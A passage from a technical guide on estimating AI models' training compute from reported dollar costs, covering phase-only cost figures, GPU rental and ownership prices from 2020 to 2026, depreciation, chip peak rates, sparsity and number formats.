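### Figures for a single phase

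The opposite mistake is to convert the cost of one phase as if it covered the whole run. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's article on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a training cost of $294,000 in the supplementary material. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that, at $2 per H800-hour, DeepSeek spent $202,000 on R1-Zero, a preliminary reasoning model, $10,000 on creating fine-tuning data, and $82,000 on R1 itself.

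All of this training started from the V3 base model, which had already cost more than $5 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. CTV News instead set the $294,000 beside Sam Altman's remark that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, which makes R1 look at least 340 times cheaper. With the base model included, R1 cost about $5.9 million, and the ratio falls to at least 17.

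Leaving out the base model distorts the compute estimate as much as it distorts the cost. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours are a twentieth of the total once the base model's hours are added. Converting $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization gives 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, while V3's pre-training alone took 3.3 × 10²⁴. A utilization of 40% is also high for RL, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, which makes poor use of their arithmetic units. At 10%, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for this phase, the $294,000 bought about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Treating that as R1's total training compute would understate it by a factor of more than 60.

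In the January dispute, Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of its first paper because the number would have revealed more chips than the company admitted to having. The hours in the breakdown published later amount to less than 12 days on 512 chips, which DeepSeek could easily have spared. This doesn't settle the matter, because the hours exclude experiments that DeepSeek mentions running on older A100 chips with a smaller model.

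*MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a similar figure, reporting that the model's "full RL training" took three weeks on 512 H800s at a rental cost of $534,700. A later passage calls the same three weeks "the complete training cycle", and a reader who saw only that passage could easily take the figure for the cost of the whole model. Before the RL, though, MiniMax had trained an existing model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 45.9 billion parameters in use per token, that step alone took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, $534,700 converts to 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of that step, and neither estimate includes the original training of MiniMax-Text-01.

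Tables that collect costs from many models make this mistake more likely. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists M1's $0.53 million in the same column as DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million. It labels M1's entry "RL stage", but a reader who copied the column without the label would conclude that M1 cost about a tenth as much as V3. The same table lists about 6 million H200-hours for Apertus and 76,000 hours on H200s and H100s for a version of Llama-SEA-LION. Both models have 70 billion parameters, but the Llama-SEA-LION figure covers only continued pre-training and instruction tuning.

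For models from 2024 and early 2025, the base model usually accounted for nearly all of the training cost. Its share will be smaller for later models. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL but was working to scale that spending up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The factor of 20 for R1 therefore shouldn't be applied to newer reasoning models.

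### Clues in a bare remark

Most speakers do not publish a table of the costs they include, so their wording is often the first hint of what a figure covers. A company that says it "trained" a model for some amount is more likely to mean the final run than one that says it "developed" or "built" the model. "Investing" and "buildouts" usually refer to hardware, and a "rental cost" almost always covers chip time alone. The wording is only useful if it is the speaker's own, because journalists write "train" for all of these, as Deccan Herald did for a purchase of servers.

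The period that a cost covers is useful evidence of what it includes, because multiplying the period by the number of chips gives chip-hours, which can be checked against the cost. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. That is about 41,000 chip-hours, so $294,000 would work out to $7.18 per chip-hour, far more than DeepSeek would plausibly have used as a price. The cost breakdown shows that the 80 hours cover only R1, while the $294,000 also includes R1-Zero and data creation. The length of the period is also a clue. Three weeks or two months suggests a training phase or a run, and a full year suggests a research budget. A total "over the company history", as SemiAnalysis put it, is not the cost of any one model.

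Precise cost figures tend to have a narrow scope. DeepSeek could state $5.576 million, and MiniMax $534,700, because each could multiply chip-hours by a price. Nobody knows the cost of a year's experiments and 200 engineers' time to four digits, so a broad total is nearly always round. A round number is much weaker evidence of a broad scope, since people also round narrow figures, as when $5.576 million became $6 million.

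If the speaker mentions salaries, data or failed attempts as part of the total, the scope is broad and the share should come from the lower rows of the table. If the speaker doesn't mention them, that is only weak evidence that the total excludes them. An executive who wants to show how much money the business needs has good reason to include them without saying so, while one who wants to advertise efficiency will leave them out.

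When a remark contains none of these clues, it is safest to use a range of shares, from 0.25 if the figure includes development compute at the high end of the factor to 1 if it covers only the final run. For a model that cost "$50 million", at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that gives between 8.9 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European threshold falls within this range even with the price and utilization held fixed.

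## Choosing a price per chip-hour: rental or ownership

The $50 million example assumed a price of $2 per H100-hour. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists July 2026 rental prices for the same chip from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 from the largest cloud companies. Using the wrong end of that range would change the compute estimate by a factor of about nine. Most of the spread comes from differences in sellers' rental terms. An estimator who knows roughly when a developer got its chips, and from whom, can rule out most of that range.

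### Kinds of rental price

The *on-demand list price* is what a provider posts for customers who want chips immediately and may stop renting at any time. It is the easiest price to find and usually the highest. Google's list price for a server with eight H100s was $88.49 an hour, or about $11.06 per chip. A *committed price* is a lower rate for customers who promise to pay for a longer period, often one or three years. A *spot price* applies to spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice, and it varies with demand. Large customers negotiate unpublished *private prices*. Some products fall between these categories, such as the prepaid blocks of H100 time that Amazon's cloud sells at $5.97 per chip-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

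List prices are a poor guide to what developers pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that providers hold an on-demand price fixed for long periods and change it only when too few or too many of their machines are in use. The posted price therefore moves in jumps and often lags behind the contract market. Most rentals run under contracts of six months or more at privately negotiated prices. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. The leading developers dominate deals of four or five years, which can each cover the equivalent of 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

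In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 rentals, at $2.74 per hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53, which is 29% higher. The two samples cover different sellers, so the percentage is only a rough measure of the gap between advertised and transaction prices.

Cottier and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the public price for a three-year commitment by default, as a stand-in for negotiated discounts that outsiders can't see. They had asked several cloud providers for custom quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be well below the public ones. On average, the three-year price came closest to what a developer would be quoted, even for a shorter contract.

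The stand-in works less well in a shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some buyers were paying extra to be sure of having chips later. The report drew on a forward curve, a set of expected future GPU prices, from the data company Silicon Data.

### Matching the price to the date of procurement

A developer that signs a contract in March pays the March price even if the model comes out in June. Cottier and colleagues therefore estimated when each developer obtained its chips by subtracting the training time, plus two months for preparation, from the model's publication date. If they didn't know the training time, they used 33 days, the median in their data. They then took the price dated nearest to the estimated date, preferring the cloud provider that the developer most likely used.

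They reported that the two-month allowance made little difference because their prices were sparse and stable. Their price data ended in 2023. Tunguz (2026) used data from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, to show how prices moved in 2026. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation successor to the H100, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. For a model released in early June, the rule above puts procurement in early March. Using the late-April price instead would cut the compute estimate by more than half.

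When a developer rents chips on a long contract, the right price may have been set well before the model was trained. SemiAnalysis found customers in early 2026 renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. If a developer is known to have rented a cluster for several years, the contract date is a better guide to the price than the date of a training run.

### Rental prices from 2020 to 2026

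Prices for the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, are the hardest to find. Cottier and colleagues put the cloud cost of training BLOOM at $1.99 million for 1.16 million A100-hours, which implies $1.71 per A100-hour. Meta's training log for OPT-175B gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for the cluster of 992 A100s, or about $2.52 per A100-hour.

H100 rental prices are much better documented. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history that starts in 2023. One-year contracts fell from about $3 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. They then rose almost 40%, to $2.35 in March 2026, though most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Demand from AI agents and image and video generation had used up the spare capacity, leaving no on-demand H100s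 by February, and a jump in memory prices had made new servers more expensive.

Prices kept rising later in the year, though unevenly. Ornn's H100 price was $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% in a month, after ranging from the mid-$2s to above $3 during those 30 days, according to the South Korean reporter 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand list prices by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Ornn's B200 price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, according to 中财网's Chinese financial news item *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

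| Date | Chip | Price per chip-hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | V100 | $1.50 | Long commitment, one provider | Li, for Lambda |
| Winter 2021–22 | A100 | $2.52 | Meta's own figure for its cluster | Cottier and colleagues |
| About 2022 | A100 | $1.71 | Cloud price, three-year commitment by default | Cottier and colleagues |
| First half of 2023 | H100 | $2.70–3.40 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
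| April–June 2024 | H100 | $2.20–2.50 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| January–March 2025 | H100 | $1.80–2.10 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.45–1.95 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | H100 | $2.10–2.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 September 2026 | H100 | $3.28 | Market index | 정 |
| 16 October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Index of completed rentals | EconoTimes |
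| From 1 October 2026 | H100 | $4.50 | On-demand list, Nebius | 钛媒体 |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Market index | Tunguz |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | Market index | Tunguz |
| 7 September 2026 | B200 | $6.75 | Market index | 정 |
| From 1 October 2026 | B200 | $8.50 | On-demand list, Nebius | 钛媒体 |
| Early December 2026 | B200 | $8.92 | Market index | 中财网 |

The SemiAnalysis ranges cover the middle half of the prices in its survey. The H100 rows do not form one continuous series, because an index of short rentals can rise while most developers still pay older contract prices. For a model trained on H100s in 2024 or 2025, the one-year contract prices are a good default, and the $2 used so far is close to them. No single default price works for Blackwell chips, even within one year.

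Recent data suggest that chip rental prices are falling. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that in late November 2026 SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Ornn's B200 price had also fallen about 9% from its peak early that month. The price of using AI models should not be used in place of chip prices, because the two moved in opposite directions during 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

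### Partners, credits and very large clusters

Some of the most important developers rent from companies that also invest in them. Microsoft has supplied and funded OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have done the same for Anthropic. An investor can charge less for computing because it profits in other ways, so the market price may be higher than what these developers pay, which would make the compute estimate too low. Cottier and colleagues used Microsoft's public cloud prices for OpenAI's models, but they warn that such prices are less reliable for an individual model whose developer has a special partnership.

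Cloud credits can also distort the estimate, because they cover a set dollar amount of computing at the provider's own rates. If a developer spends $100 million in credits at a list price of $4 per chip-hour, it gets 25 million chip-hours. An estimator who assumed a negotiated price of $2 would count 50 million. The estimate may also be too low if the person reporting the total counted only cash and left out the credits.

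Company filings have begun to reveal what large private contracts cost, but rarely with enough detail to work out a price per chip-hour. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* describes an agreement that gives Anthropic all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds more than 220,000 GPUs. Dividing the monthly payment by 220,000 chips and 730 hours gives at most $7.78 per chip-hour. That is an average over H100s, H200s (H100s with more memory) and much faster GB200s, in unknown proportions, so it can't be paired with any one chip's peak rate. The agreement has also changed, and by October 2026 Anthropic's filing showed about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery under two agreements, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

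Anthropic also pays several prices at once. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company's amended filing put its more expensive short-term compute at $5.0 billion for one quarter. Longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others came to $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026. When a developer splits its money between two prices, the right average is total dollars divided by total chip-hours. If half the money went on chips at $12 an hour and half on the same chips at $6, the average price would be $8, not $9, because the cheaper half buys twice as many hours.

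A more basic objection is that market prices mostly describe small clusters. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them, and few companies can rent out clusters that large. Buyers at that scale might get a bulk discount, or they might pay extra because supply is scarce. There is evidence for both from 2026. Before SpaceX's price cut, small customers were paying about $15 per chip-hour for Blackwell chips that cost Anthropic and Google $10 to $12. But Robonomics' *SpaceX* reports that Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX at an implied $11.50 per chip-hour, above the public prices of $10.50 and $9.08 it found for comparable chips. Google reportedly owns about 6% of SpaceX, so that price may not reflect an ordinary sale.

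The objection is right that public price lists don't show what a frontier developer pays. But these comparisons differ by roughly 10% to 40%, much less than the error from confusing a hyperscale list price with a contract price. For a very large cluster, it makes sense to start from a contract price for the right chip and date, then widen the range on both sides.

### A price basis set by law

A legal threshold in dollars has to specify a price for compute, since otherwise two developers could report different costs for identical training runs. SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, used the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed it. A developer that owned its chips would therefore have had to value its training run as if it had rented them.

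The choice of price basis mattered because the bill's compute and cost thresholds coincided at about $1.42 per H100-hour. Even the bottom of the October 2025 contract range, $1.45, was above that price. But at an ownership cost of $1 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost $70 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

"Average market price" is still open to interpretation. In October 2026, the same run would have cost $192 million at the price of completed rentals and $248 million at the median advertised price. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has no cost condition, so developers don't need to choose a price to know whether a model counts as a frontier model.

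### What an owned chip costs per hour

Cottier and colleagues calculate the ownership cost of a chip-hour, meaning lost value plus electricity, in several steps, shown here for an A100.

The first step is the acquisition cost. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020, but it needs a server around it, with processors, memory and links to the other chips inside. Dividing the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU server by the price of eight separate GPUs gives a factor of 1.66 for the A100. For the older P100 and V100 the factors were 1.54 and 1.69, and Cottier and colleagues use the average of all three, 1.64, when they have no figure for a particular chip. The servers also need a network between them. They estimate that this takes 19% of the cost of a cluster, so they divide the server cost by 0.81, which is the same as multiplying by 1.23:

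$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600

If the known price is for a whole server, the estimator omits the first factor, divides the price by the number of chips in the server, and multiplies by 1.23.

The second step is the chip's value when training begins. Newer chips offer more computing per dollar each year, which makes older ones worth less. Cottier and colleagues assume that value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which means dividing it by 10^0.14, or about 1.38. They start the clock 90 days after a GPU goes on sale, to allow for delivery. For a run that begins 1.6 years after that:

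$30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.6) ≈ $18,300

The third step is the loss per hour. A decline of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year is the same as a continuous loss of 0.14 × ln 10, or 32%, of the current value per year. Over a full year the loss is only 28%, because the value that is left to lose keeps shrinking. For a run of a few months the difference is negligible, so the hourly loss is simply the annual rate divided by the 8,760 hours in a year:

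$18,300 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 ≈ $0.67

Electricity adds little to the cost of ownership. An eight-chip A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, or about 0.81 kilowatts per chip. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPU servers average 75% of their maximum power and that a large company's data centre needs another 10% for cooling and power distribution. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $0.05 per chip-hour, which brings the total ownership cost to $0.72.

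The rate of decline is the weakest part of the calculation. It is based on the long-run improvement in GPUs, not on sales of used chips, and real prices have not followed it closely. Under the formula, a chip loses almost half its value in two years, but a new A100 still sold for $12,500 in 2022, only 17% less than in 2020. The estimated costs do not depend much on the rate, however. With a slower decline, a chip loses a smaller share of its value each year but is worth more when training begins, and the two effects partly cancel. Lowering the rate from 0.14 to 0.10 reduced the estimated costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%.

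### Straight-line depreciation

Company accountants use a simpler method, dividing the purchase price evenly over a fixed number of years. For the A100, five years gives:

$30,600 ÷ (5 × 8,760) ≈ $0.70

The straight-line cost of $0.70 an hour is almost the same as $0.67, but mainly because of the chip's age. Under the formula from Cottier and colleagues, an A100 loses about $1.13 of value an hour when new and only $0.43 at three years old, while the straight-line cost stays at $0.70. The two methods agree about a year and a half after purchase, but when the chip is new or three years old, the higher figure is about 60% above the lower.

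In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over as many as six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five for part of its equipment. An A100 costs $0.58 an hour if its price is spread over six years and $0.87 if spread over four, so choosing the shorter period can raise an owner's reported cost by half for the same computing.

Investors disagree about whether these depreciation periods are too long. In 2025 the short-seller Michael Burry accused large technology companies of using them to inflate their profits. If Burry was right, the true cost per chip-hour is higher than the accounts show. Rental prices so far support the longer periods. Between early 2023 and April 2026, the price of a one-year H100 contract fell by only about 8% a year on average, compared with 28% in the formula. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand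 for running freely downloadable models can keep older GPUs useful for longer than depreciation schedules assume. Ornn makes its money from trading in GPU time, but the contract prices are consistent with its argument.

An estimator converting a reported cost should use the same method the developer used. An executive of a company that owns its chips is likely to have a figure from the finance department, which probably calculated it using the straight-line depreciation period in the company's accounts. The estimator should use that period to recover the chip-hours, even if Burry was right about the economics.

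### Google's TPUs

Google designs its own chips, so it does not pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. Cottier and colleagues had no sale price to start from, so they calculated a low and a high value for each chip version and took the geometric mean.

The low value starts from the manufacturing cost of an H100 system, about $8,665 per chip, scaled by the TPU's speed relative to the H100 and adjusted for the date, since the same performance cost more to produce in earlier years. Removing the server's share leaves $2,203 for the TPU v4 of 2021. This is probably too low, because it ignores the cost of designing the chip. The high value, $12,119, is what a GPU of the same speed would have sold for, and it includes a seller's profit that Google doesn't pay. The geometric mean of the two values is about $5,200, and the results for the three earlier TPU versions are all within a few hundred dollars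 of that.

With the server and network factors included, a TPU v4 costs about $10,400. After 1.6 years it loses about $0.23 of value an hour, roughly a third as much as the A100. Its peak rate is 28% of the H100's, or about 277 trillion operations per second, compared with the A100's 312 trillion. So at equal utilization, Google got about 2.6 times as many operations per dollar of lost value from a TPU v4 as it would have from an A100. The ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 6, depending on where the true cost lies between the low and high values.

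Only Google has that advantage. Anthropic pays Google's price when it trains on rented TPUs, so an estimator should use a rental price for those runs. EconoTimes notes that Google began recording revenue from TPU system sales in the second quarter of 2026, which may lead to better evidence on TPU costs.

### What the ownership formula leaves out

The formula covers chips, servers, networking and electricity. It omits the data centre building, maintenance and site staff. It also omits financing and idle time, whose effects are easier to estimate.

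The cost of owning chips includes interest on the money tied up in them, whether the company borrowed that money or could have invested it elsewhere. On an A100 worth $18,300, interest comes to $0.15 an hour at 7% a year and $0.31 at 15%. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt, while buyers of its newer bonds want 15% to 16%.

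A chip loses value even when it is idle, so if a cluster is busy 80% of the time, each useful hour costs as much as 1.25 hours of ownership. Adding 7% interest and 20% idle time to the A100 example raises the cost from $0.72 to about $1.08 per useful hour. Renting an A100 in the same period cost about $1.71 per hour. More than a third of the gap between the rental price and the original $0.72 therefore comes from interest and idle time, which owners also pay for but which are missing from the formula. The rest covers the provider's buildings, staff and profit.

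### Choosing between the two

Cottier and colleagues estimate that renting costs about twice as much as owning on average, which is why the literature gives GPT-4's training cost as both $78 million and $40 million. In a conversion from dollars to compute, the lower ownership cost gives the higher estimate. If a developer spent $10 million on a final training run on A100s at 40% utilization, a rental price of $1.71 per chip-hour implies 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while an ownership cost of $0.72 implies 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

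The average factor of two comes from models released up to the end of 2023. The gap between rental prices and ownership costs appears wider for Blackwell chips in late 2026. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $3.99 million for a GB300 rack of 72 Blackwell chips. That is $55,400 per chip, or $68,200 with the network factor. Under the formula, a new chip at that cost loses $2.51 in value per hour. The median on-demand price for the similar B300 was $7.98 per hour in August 2026, about three times as much.

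A second calculation gives a similar answer. According to 中财网, cloud companies were recovering the cost of their chips in about nine months of rent. At that rate, a year's rent is 133% of the purchase cost. The formula's annual loss is at most 32% of the purchase cost, so the ratio is about four. Both calculations use short-term prices, and a developer with an older contract may pay much less. Still, anyone converting a cost from 2026 should work out both the rental and ownership prices for the chip instead of doubling or halving one to estimate the other.

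The rental basis is right for a developer that rents, using a committed price from the time of procurement. For example, Meta trained OPT-175B on a rented cluster for a total of $1.98 million, judging by its log. That is closer to Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate of $1.5 million than to their ownership estimate of $0.7 million. The ownership basis usually fits better for a developer that owns its chips. BLOOM ran on a French public supercomputer, and its share of the project's budget came to about $1.2 million, which is closer to the ownership estimate of $0.8 million than to the rental estimate of $1.99 million.

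An exception applies when an owner prices training at a rental rate, as DeepSeek did for V3. Converting DeepSeek's figure at an ownership cost would give far too many chip-hours. If an owner describes a figure as a rental cost or gives an hourly rate, the estimator should use that rate, because the aim is to undo the owner's calculation, whatever the chips really cost.

A company can also switch between renting and owning chips. Anthropic has mostly rented, but its filing for a stock market listing includes plans for its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A rental price that suits its 2024 models may not suit those it trains a few years later.

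When a remark doesn't indicate whether the cost reflects rental or ownership, the estimator should convert the figure both ways and report the range. If a single central value is needed, the estimator can use the geometric mean of the two A100 prices, about $1.11 an hour. The $10 million then converts to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each end of the range is about a factor of 1.5 away. If the developer is known to rent, even from a partner on secret terms, the central value should move toward the rental result.

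## From chip-hours to operations: chip generation, number format and utilization

After choosing a price per chip-hour, an estimator still needs the chip's peak rate and utilization, and developers that withhold their training compute rarely disclose either. The choice of chip greatly affects the estimate. At 40% utilization, $10 million buys 2.7 times as many operations on H100s at $2 an hour as on A100s at $1.71.

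### Peak rates by chip

These rates are for one chip, in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 125 | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | – |
| Nvidia H100 and H800 | 989 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 459 |
| Google TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 918 |
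| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 |

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* list the rates for Google's and Amazon's chips. The published rate for the TPU 8t, Google's training chip for 2026, is 12,600 trillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Google Cloud says 4-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's throughput, which implies about 6,300 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

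The H800 is a version of the H100 that complies with US export rules. It has slower links between chips and, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), weaker 64-bit arithmetic, but language models don't use that format.

Nvidia also sells slower versions of its chips on PCIe cards, which plug into ordinary servers. Nvidia's V100 page lists a peak of 112 trillion operations per second for the PCIe card and 125 trillion for the faster version. Epoch AI recommends assuming the faster version for a model trained on a large cluster. The two versions' figures are easy to mix up. Denain and Wu use the faster version's 16-bit peak for the H800, but their 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion matches the PCIe card in Nvidia's H100 datasheet, which lists 1,979 trillion for the faster version. The mismatch affects only their estimate for MiniMax-M2.

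### Advertised rates that assume sparsity

Nvidia's web page for the H100 lists its 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the rate in the table above, and marks the number with an asterisk. An older Nvidia datasheet (2024) explains the asterisk: "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity".

Sparsity lets the chip skip half the multiplications when two of every four weights are zero. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern, and Epoch AI considers the feature relevant only to running finished models. Using 1,979 in the round-number example would double the estimate from 7.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and push the model over the European threshold. Because 1,979 is also the H100's 8-bit peak without sparsity, it looks plausible, so an estimator who finds it in someone else's calculation has to check which format it refers to.

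Figures for whole systems must also be divided by the number of chips. Nvidia gives a GB300 rack of 72 chips a 16-bit rate of 360 petaFLOP/s with sparsity (a petaFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion operations per second). That is 5 petaFLOP/s per chip, or 2.5 after halving to remove the effect of sparsity. *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*, a page by the reseller Exxact, lists 36 petaFLOP/s for a board of eight B200s, which comes to 2.25 per chip by the same method. Nvidia's DGX B200 datasheet (2026) lists 8-bit rates for its eight chips both with sparsity (72 petaFLOP/s) and without (36), and only the second is usable.

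Halving is not always correct. Nvidia's page for Rubin, its newest generation, already gives training rates without sparsity. Amazon's sparse 16-bit rate for Trainium3 is 2,517 trillion operations per second, nearly four times the dense rate. Press tables sometimes mix dense and sparse rates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the dense 8-bit rate for the B200, 4.5 petaFLOP/s, but the sparse one for its successor, the B300, 10 petaFLOP/s. This makes the newer chip appear more than twice as fast. Nvidia's own comparison gives a dense rate of 5 petaFLOP/s for Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation.

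### Operations per dollar

An A100 at $1.50 an hour and 40% utilization performs 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. An H100 at $2 performs 7.1 × 10¹⁷, or about 2.4 times as many, because it is 3.2 times as fast and costs a third more. The prices collected earlier give these results for other chips and dates, all at 40% utilization:

| Chip | Date | Price per chip-hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
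| V100 | 2020 | $1.50 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| A100 | About 2022 | $1.71 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100 | 2024–2025 | $2.00 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | Early March 2026 | $2.31 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100 | 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | 7 September 2026 | $6.75 | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

Until early 2026, each chip generation at least doubled the compute a dollar bought. By September 2026, the B200's advantage over the H100 had shrunk to about 11% because its rental price had risen much faster. NVIDIA advertised nearly twice the training performance per dollar of the previous generation in a December 2025 headline on its *Blackwell Ultra* page, but a buyer's gain depends on the month of the contract. For a model trained in 2026, the rental price may therefore be more useful for estimating compute than the type of chip.

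### Inferring the generation from the date

If the developer doesn't name its chip, the training start date narrows the possibilities. Nvidia's datasheets date the V100 to July 2017 (Nvidia, 2017) and the A100 to July 2020 (Nvidia, 2020). Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, with a preliminary 16-bit speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second (Nvidia, 2022). Large clusters of a new chip appear some time after its announcement. SemiAnalysis' price history for H100 contracts begins in 2023, so a large run that started in 2021 or 2022 most likely used A100s, and one that started in 2024 most likely used H100s.

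The developer's identity also helps narrow down which chip was used. Epoch AI assumes that Google trains on the TPU generation current at the time. Cloud customers could not generally rent Ironwood TPUs until late 2025, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025), but Google may have used them earlier. A Chinese model from 2024 was probably trained on H800s or older chips.

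The date of a training run rules out chips that didn't exist yet, but the run may have used older ones. Customers were still renewing H100 contracts in early 2026, so a 2026 model didn't necessarily use Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI's older guide lists an average speed for each year's hardware, which can serve as a last resort when the chip is unknown. Picking the most likely chip is safer, though. The guide's 16-bit average for 2019 is 420 trillion operations per second, more than three times the V100's peak, so it can't be the speed of a single GPU from that year.

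Some runs took place when developers could have used either of two chip generations. For example, a developer that spent $10 million in 2023 could have used A100s at $1.50 per chip-hour, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or H100s at $2, which gives 7.1 × 10²⁴. The geometric mean is 4.6 × 10²⁴, about a factor of 1.5 from each estimate.

If the developer is known to have used both chips, the estimator should convert the spending on each separately and add the results. With $5 million spent on each, the A100s contribute 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations and the H100s 3.6 × 10²⁴, totaling 5.1 × 10²⁴. Averaging the two prices and the two peak rates first gives about 5.4 × 10²⁴, which is slightly too high because the cheaper A100s account for more than half of the hours.

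### When to use the 8-bit peak

A format with fewer bits is less precise but faster. According to Nvidia's 2022 announcement, 8-bit numbers take half the storage of 16-bit ones and double the chip's throughput. Training in 8 bits still uses other formats for steps that need more precision.

Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the format affects only the speed. An estimator should use the 8-bit peak only if the developer reports training in 8 bits and the utilization is a share of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3's partly 8-bit training, for example, ran at 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying either percentage by its own peak gives the right estimate, but multiplying 35% by the 8-bit peak doubles it.

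Many developers calculate utilization against the 16-bit peak, whatever format they train in. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines utilization this way. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does the same for 4-bit training and notes that utilization can then exceed 100%. The result is a valid measure of speed, but multiplying it by the GB300's 4-bit peak of 15,000 trillion operations per second would overstate the compute sixfold.

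When a developer reports 8-bit training but no utilization, the 16-bit peak with an ordinary utilization is a better default than the 8-bit peak. It would have worked well for DeepSeek-V3. Switching to 8-bit doubles the peak arithmetic speed, but memory and the links between chips don't speed up as much, so 8-bit runs rarely go twice as fast.

The choice of number format will matter more for future models. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but a Rubin chip is more than four times as fast, so using the wrong peak speed for a Rubin run would change the compute estimate by more than a factor of four. SemiAnalysis explains that Nvidia widened Rubin's matrix circuits only for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic because it expects most training to move to those formats.

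For old models, the risk is overestimating compute by using a chip's 16-bit peak when training used 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes 32-bit arithmetic for most models trained before 2019, and the V100's 32-bit peak is 15.7 trillion operations per second, an eighth of its 16-bit peak.

### How developers measure utilization

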